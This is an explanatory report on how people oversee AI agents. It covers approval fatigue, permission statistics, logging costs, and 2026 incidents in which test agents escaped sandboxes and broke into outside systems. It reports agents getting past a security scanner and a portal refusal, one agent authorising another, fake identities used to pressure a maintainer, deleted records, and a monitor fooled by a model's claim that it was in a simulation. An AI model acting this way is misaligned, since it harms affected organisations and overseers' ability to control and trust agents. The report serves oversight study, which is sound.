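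While an agent worked, people watched it more closely when the task was important or risky, and less closely once it had performed well several times. Deadlines also mattered. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would generate the code, test it and ship it without reading it. Afterwards, many relied on the list of changes or the agent's logs, but 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read.

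#### Why an approval may not express a preference

A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing so many similar requests. Another found that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Neither person's click on "allow" would mean that they had carefully decided to trust the agent.

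Some proposed systems learn from past decisions which actions to approve automatically. Suppose a clerk hurriedly approves 200 payment requests at the end of a quarter. The system might infer that the clerk no longer needs to see such requests and start approving them automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that developers not treat repeated approval, by itself, as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

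Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the limits they had tried to set. A refusal might mean "do not read my password file" or "do nothing that needs my password", and current permission prompts don't distinguish between the two. Even an agent that stays within its permissions can do too much. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

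#### What people cannot report about themselves

Survey answers describe what people believe they do. In this survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63% said they sometimes doubted agents' accounts of what they were doing. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but the researchers had no logs to check this against. Respondents also cannot report the bad actions they approved without noticing, which matter most for judging oversight. They were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

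### What usage records add

Developers' records don't depend on users' memory because they capture what users clicked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and of individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models.

When these data were collected, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

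Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons users gave for interrupting only partly support it. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Such interruptions help steer the work, but they don't show that users would spot a dangerous command. When nobody interrupted a turn, the records also don't show whether the user watched it and saw no reason to step in or was out of the room.

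Some of the apparent effect of experience may arise because the heaviest users were different from the start. Everyone in this comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions when the study was published in February must have averaged about five a day.

Most turns were short enough to follow, with a median length of about 45 seconds, but the longest were not. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

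Among roughly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 80% appeared to come from an agent with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. That involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as an upper limit. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The low percentage shows that the 65% share of action tools in downloads is a poor measure of risky behaviour.

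#### Approving almost everything

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, because most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more suggestive of fatigue because they are evidently willing to refuse. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think it unsafe.

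A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues were too short to detect it. However, the testers had little reason to protect an environment that wasn't their own, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

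An automatic reviewer that Anthropic calls "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands. It checks each tool call with a classifier, lets safe actions proceed, and returns the session to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for this test, so the comparison is incomplete.

The test also gives a rare measure of what a person adds to an automatic reviewer. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to just under 90%. The gain was small mostly because the testers had a low catch rate overall, but their rate was also well below its usual level on the commands that the classifier missed, as expected from the formula for correlated reviewers.

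In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic reports that, among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that users had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

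Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, as the safe way to avoid permission prompts. But each new capability has to be configured, which may explain why many users prefer to switch the prompts off.

### Supervising agents inside AI companies

AI companies also supervise agents that their own staff use, sometimes before customers have access to the same model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. A limited group had been using the model, and it had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests did not cover. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, it took steps to get past a security scanner and openly wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so.

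OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, trained the model further and gave users more visibility and control. It also added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring, which follows a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be working around an instruction or a safety boundary. OpenAI says checking each action separately is not enough, because a sequence of allowed actions may still lead to an unwanted outcome. It restored limited access after making these changes.

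Suppose the invoice agent submits a payment of 86,400, the system refuses it because the limit is 50,000, and the agent then submits two payments of 43,200. A check on single payments passes both, but a monitor with a record of the refusal has good reason to pause the session. If that monitor rereads the whole session after each of 1,000 actions, however, it reads about 500 times as much as a monitor that looks at each action once.

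IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed the model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably over long runs. A company that tells an agent to draft payments but not issue them should therefore not rely on the agent to retain that instruction hours later, and the payment service needs its own record of the restriction.

OpenAI reports that doing better on the tests it built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's assessment of its own model, but the account is still useful because it describes a pause that actually happened and because internal use revealed problems that earlier testing had missed.

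Srikumar and Nguyen report that in June 2026 Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring internal agents that write code and act on company systems. The company expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee them. Google DeepMind is part of one of the world's richest companies, so smaller firms that use agents in critical work may find these costs harder to bear.

### Too much to log

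A company could log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents so that it can find out afterwards what an agent did. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, collect their credit histories and look for compliance risks. They argue that keeping and processing all the logs would be impractically expensive.

Reviewing agents' records can be expensive. After its agents gained unauthorised access to outside websites, OpenAI began searching 50 petabytes of data to find out what the agents had done. The Indian Express reports that the review costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI uses AI to help sift the data and plans to increase the computing power.

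Companies that protect computer networks faced a similar problem and often recorded only a sample of traffic, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but less well for reconstructing a particular event. Suppose an improper payment involves five linked actions. If the company records a random 10% of all actions, it has a one in 100,000 chance of recording all five. If it instead records every action in a random 10% of sessions, it has a complete record of one such payment in ten. It could also record every payment in full and sample only routine work such as reading files, but then it might know that money had left the account without knowing which document had misled the agent.

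*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed practitioners and found that 58% wanted lasting records of what their agents had done, although many already skipped some of the information they had. The paper suggests that tools should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and resource use. Tools can still keep a full log for the rare case in which somebody needs it.

### Records split between firms

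Even a company that can afford to log everything may not have all the information. In the invoice example, no single company can reconstruct the whole payment from its own records. The model's developer may have the text the model read and wrote, the company that deployed the agent knows who started the task and which order the invoice matched, and the bank knows whether the money moved.

In its own study, Anthropic could see only part of what agents did and how they were supervised. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could not reliably link separate requests from customers' agents into sessions. It could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests, and some agents that seemed to run unsupervised may have had a person checking their work later in a system Anthropic could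 not see.

The gaps are larger when agents from different companies interact. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that no single company can see the whole interaction and that good tools for monitoring it don't yet exist. For example, if a supplier's agent negotiates a new price with the invoice agent, both companies may have the messages, but each may have a record of only its own agent's reasoning and tool calls.

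Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model an agent ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want privacy rules built in from the start, covering what companies log, who may see it and how long they keep it. A shared format would make the records easier to compare, but companies would also have to agree to exchange them and to use a common reference number for each task. Without that number, an auditor has to match records by time and amount, which is little help if a company made five payments of the same amount in one week.

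## What reported incidents show about detection and response

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against other organisations' computer systems. All the agents were working on internal tests, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The organisations involved have since published timelines detailed enough to show who noticed each incident, how long that took and who could have stopped it.

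### The four main incidents

In July, OpenAI asked agents to solve cybersecurity problems in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of them got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the problems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was (*The Record*, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

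OpenAI's technical report shows that the company didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face and asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led staff to the agents. On 20 July they found credentials among the agents' files that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and they told Hugging Face.

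The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents on 24 July, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

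AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which AISI deliberately allowed seven models internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

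In the fourth incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent did this after the portal refused it certain information. The agent read internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

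### How long detection and response took

In the table below, the operator is the organisation that was running the agents.

| Incident | How the operator found out | First intrusion or attempt to detection by the operator | Detection to containment | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Later review of records | Up to 54 days | At least 34 days, until the portal went offline | At least 29 days |
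| Hugging Face | Security alert | 8 days | 1 day for the test, 6 days for the main model | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Later review of records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Tests already stopped | 3 days |
| AISI's tests | Security alert | About 3 days | About 1 hour | Up to 7 days |

The Medicare figures are bounds because OpenAI may have known before 12 August. Press accounts that count from 18 June to 10 September give a gap of 84 days between the intrusion and the e-mail, but they mix American and Australian dates. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days.

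In most of these cases, noticing the problem took much longer than stopping the agent. AISI stopped the runs an hour after the alert, but its agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions three days earlier, on 25 July. Halving the time to notice would have saved a day and a half, while halving the time to respond would have saved only half an hour.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Nobody was watching the runs, but even a slow reviewer could have stopped some of them partway through.

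An internal agent at Meta reportedly exposed data for two hours in March. Unlike the other figures, this total can't be divided into detection and response times.

### What went wrong

#### Unclear authority

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. This turned out to be false, and the prompts didn't instruct the models to stay off the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Anthropic asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). AISI's prompts similarly did not forbid agents to deceive people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

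Anthropic's later assessment gives some idea of how much clearer limits would help. Researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded incidents and changed what they could see. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Adding evidence that the systems under attack were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, until that evidence was unambiguous. The two experiments changed different information, so they don't establish whether Mythos 5 would have obeyed an explicit ban.

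The Medicare portal did give a clear refusal, and the agent found a way around it. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face describes the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over a similar doubt about its authority, and a third then posted "GO" on a message board the agents had set up and gave the hesitating agent a six-minute deadline. Nobody had authorised the third agent to approve anything. The exchange shows why a system has to check where an approval came from, since an agent may treat another agent's message as permission.

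Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe there was no solution within the rules. An operator can reduce the pressure to break rules by checking that each task is solvable and telling the agent when to give up. These steps would not have prevented every violation, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the information they needed.

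#### Excess access

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI gave many separate test runs the same credential for an internal software service that could reach the internet. The agents needed to install software, but did not need to communicate through the service or send requests to outside websites.

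These are failures of least privilege, but reading the list of permissions would not have revealed all of them. Anthropic's models had internet access even though their listed permissions did not allow it. Anthropic now wants its partners to test the isolation of each environment before every evaluation. In such tests, AISI now requires a justification for internet access, which it used to grant by default.

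Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' capabilities. This is safe only if the environment is properly sealed, and because this one was not, there was little to stop the models.

#### Missed signals

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

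- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the internal software service had failed, another alert led staff to discover that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

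OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Another team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about it or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others.

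The staff on call on 27 June could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. Nobody can say whether stopping it would have prevented the break-in, because the agents later found a different way out. But the decision not to stop it shows that an alert and a working off switch are not enough if the person who receives the alert does not understand its significance. In July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and then let similar agents resume the same kind of task. A company would make the same mistake if it cancelled an improper payment and restarted its invoice agent without asking why the agent had tried to get around its limit.

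The alert on 19 July was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not by the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to connect them with the attack.

At Anthropic, live monitoring covered only some high-risk tests. For most others, the company ran automated reviews on a sample of records after the tests had finished. It had the least visibility into tests at outside partners. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which is a predictable risk when most alarms are false.

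Operators cannot rely on the organisations affected to notice, either. Services Australia missed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. Outsiders caught some other intrusions. Hugging Face shut the agents out before OpenAI knew about them, and a public software registry automatically removed a malicious package uploaded by Mythos 5 after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

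Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cyberattack classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three original incidents, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two. Another monitor, which read the models' chains of thought after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the cases after it knew what had happened, so monitors could perform worse on the next, unfamiliar incident.

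#### Slow notification

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the intrusion and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

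OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2.42 in the morning to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw it nearly 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began to check the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The agency rated the incident low-impact, which may help explain why news of it took another four days to reach the prime minister's office. A direct call to the government's cybersecurity staff would probably have saved several days.

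Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should have informed the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information. Early notices may contain errors. Anthropic notified organisations within three days of identifying its incidents and later had to correct parts of its public account. But an organisation can start repairing a flaw in its system before anyone knows why an agent exploited it.

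In another case, independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had been almost unused for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

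No existing reporting deadline clearly applied to the wiki. The Next Web points out that the European code of practice OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that US transparency laws did not cover such events. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI has since adopted its own disclosure framework and published six more incidents under it. The framework is voluntary, and Australia is considering mandatory reporting.

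### Why the incidents give no general failure rate

These incidents became public because someone looked for them and then chose, or was forced, to disclose them. Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. A company that searches thoroughly can therefore look worse than one that never searches.

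Many more cases exist than the public has details of. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company on 16 November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". According to Inc. Russia, the suit alleges at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unpublished. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Two months before the suit, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI about a staff member's reported remark on "related incidents" inside the company.

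Affected organisations may also prefer not to disclose incidents. The tabled documents show that the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare incident without mutual agreement. Reports of near misses would make the record less selective. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one that OpenAI published on 18 November, about an agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

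Most incident reports also lack a usable count of the times nothing went wrong. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, but BTW Media warns against calculating a percentage from this, because the runs differed in model, setup, date and opportunity to do harm. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no others as serious. Many of those records came from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so dividing four by 481 million would be even less informative.

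AISI's figures come closest to an incident rate. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rates also apply only to a hard task with open internet access and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off.

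Those conditions probably make the incidents a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it designed after the incident. Problems have also been reported in ordinary use. A machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting customers' files without consent, but such summaries are weak evidence. The test incidents are more informative about oversight inside AI companies, where staff regularly run powerful models with reduced safeguards.

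First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' training, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that claim, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. The later assessment also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. The Australian government first said that OpenAI's agents had made only normal visits to three other websites. OpenAI later confirmed that they had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government sites. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in which the incidents occurred.

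## Who may authorise, restrict or stop an AI system

In the 2026 incidents, only the organisations that ran the agents could switch them off. Hugging Face could block access to its own platform and Services Australia could take its portal offline, but neither could halt an agent. Laws, standards and company policies now give some of this power to others, including regulators, auditors and outside evaluators. These arrangements work only if the people in charge learn of a problem in time and have both the power to act and functioning controls.

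### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button" and to disregard, override or reverse its output (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, appoints the overseers and must ensure they have the necessary training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The power to stop the system therefore lies with the deployer, which relies on the provider for much of its information.

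A stop button is fairly easy to build, but reversing an output may be impossible, for example when an agent has sent money to a fraudster. Article 14 also depends on the overseer noticing the problem. In Yan's trial, people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. A company could therefore comply with the Article and still get little protection from it.

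Many agents fall outside these rules. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The list covers an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that pays suppliers, even if a mistake could bankrupt the company.

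The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, companies can follow Article 14 voluntarily, but no authority can use it to penalise them for an agent without a stop button.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents even where it applies. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company involved has a distinct role. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessor who approved the system after the trial at Anthropic would have known little about how it would behave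 at the newspaper.

### Powers over developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which most agents use. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers that do not comply.

This is a strong power, but the Commission can hardly use it to stop an agent in the middle of a task, because requesting documents and testing a model take time. The power applies to models on the European market, but it is less clear whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally, as in the tests that led to the main incidents of 2026.

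Enforcement is divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division harder to apply, which could delay intervention. If a German firm builds an agent on an American company's model and the agent misbehaves, officials may first have to work out whether the model or the software around it is at fault. The regulators also need technical experts, whom governments struggle to afford.

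Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so an auditor who finds a serious failing has no legal power under it to make the company stop. Illinois has an audit law, which companies cannot abandon as they could the voluntary accord.

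Both kinds of audit mostly examine past events. If an invoice agent exceeds its limit in March, an auditor who visits in June might discover this long after the money has gone. The finding could still prevent a repeat, provided someone has the authority to keep the agent switched off until the company fixes the cause.

### A financial regulator's findings

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, applies its existing rules to AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms and their senior managers decide whether to deploy an agent. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says they cannot outsource responsibility to technology suppliers or the model itself. If they break the rules, the FCA can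 fine or prosecute them, or ban individuals from regulated work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

Personal penalties give managers a strong reason to stop a dangerous agent, but only if they hear about the danger. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice released on 19 October, suggests that some managers would not hear about it. Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Some firms also lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. Others did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*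 (2026).

In effect, some of these firms had skipped the kind of authorisation in which a senior official approves a system and accepts the risk. The findings don't show how common this is, because the FCA presents its examples as illustrations. They include 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). But many firms could face the same problem. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

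CMS, a law firm, asks whether a firm could suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and the remaining staff can process 500 by hand. If the finance manager stops the agent for a month, 1,500 invoices go unpaid, so the manager has good reason to hesitate despite having full authority to stop it. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options, which in this example might mean keeping enough trained clerks or a simpler payment program.

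### Ten principles and who carries them out

In most companies, no single person or supplier controls everything an agent needs. A company may run a second firm's agent, built on a third firm's model, on computers rented from a fourth. Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents in their companion report to the Singapore Consensus, and divide the work among these parties. The table gives examples of the duties, and a dash means the report lists none specifically for cloud providers.

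| Principle | Agent's developer | Deployer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Checks tool access before each call | Decides which actions need new approval | Isolates the agent's files and network |
| Traceable identity | Builds the system that issues credentials | Manages and renews credentials | Ties credentials to one running environment |
| Auditability | Builds logs of actions, results and reasoning | Protects the logs and acts on alerts | – |
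| Validated deployment | Builds realistic tests | Decides how much autonomy to allow | – |
| Adversarial resilience | Tests the agent against attacks | Tests its own tools and connections | Offers scans for weaknesses |
| Multi-agent stability | Sets rules for delegation between agents | Tests the agents together | – |
| Runtime assurance | Builds ways to restore the agent's memory | Sets thresholds for intervention | Clears each session when it ends |
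| Interruptibility | Builds stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop | Decides when to use them | May have to reverse the agent's effects |
| Legibility | Builds explanations of plans and tool choices | Chooses which decisions to flag to users | – |
| Human oversight | Builds ways for the agent to pause and ask | Matches the type of review to the risk | – |

The parties who divide this work need to keep each other informed. For example, the model's developer should announce important changes to the model, because each one may require a new check of the agent's credentials. If the developer releases a new version without announcing it, the company will be running a system that the finance director has not approved.

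Several parties may also share a single duty. Bengio and colleagues assign the task of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which could be the deployer, the cloud provider or both. With the invoice agent, either could restore a deleted file, but they would need the bank to retrieve a payment. A company should assign these duties in its contracts before it deploys the agent, so that suppliers don't each expect another to act in an emergency.

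#### Which principles are mature

Bengio and colleagues find the strongest agreement on least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, both in official guidance and in developers' practice. Developers can often use existing tools to apply principles that come from ordinary computer security. Methods for testing agents before release are less established. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and securing the outside tools that agents depend on is still a research problem.

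Official documents and developers often agree more about what people should be able to do with deployed agents than about how to make it possible. European, Chinese and Singaporean documents all call for ways to stop an agent, and leading developers agree that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. Methods for limiting an agent without shutting it down are still developing. IBM proposes a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing the agent's tool calls and ends, in critical cases, with a permanent shutdown. Many official frameworks also require explanations, but conventional explanation methods work less well for long series of actions. Developers acknowledge that approval fatigue weakens human oversight.

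These assessments come largely from policy documents and developers' own descriptions, so they are better evidence that people agree on these principles than that the principles work. Least privilege is one of the most mature principles, yet OpenAI gave many separate test runs a shared credential for a service that could reach the internet. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

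The ten principles address agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused, but not agents that work exactly as built and pursue the wrong goal effectively. They also do not cover how to retire an agent, which involves withdrawing its credentials and ending any background tasks while preserving the records.

### Agents that work across organisations

A company's power to stop agents weakens when its agent deals with someone else's. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In a shared marketplace, each organisation controls its own agents and relies on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common rules, and a company can protect itself only by checking and containing each interaction. They warn that companies can misjudge which situation they are in. For example, a firm that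 builds a service for human customers may think it controls the whole system, but this stops being true when a customer sends an agent.

According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA said in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instructions at all.

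The technical standards firms would need to authorise AI agents are incomplete. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 uses of agents with what OAuth, the common protocol for delegating access, can do. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it describes gaps without proposing solutions. For example, OAuth has no standard way to mark a request as coming from an agent, so a service has to guess from signs such as unusually heavy traffic and may lock a customer's account by mistake.

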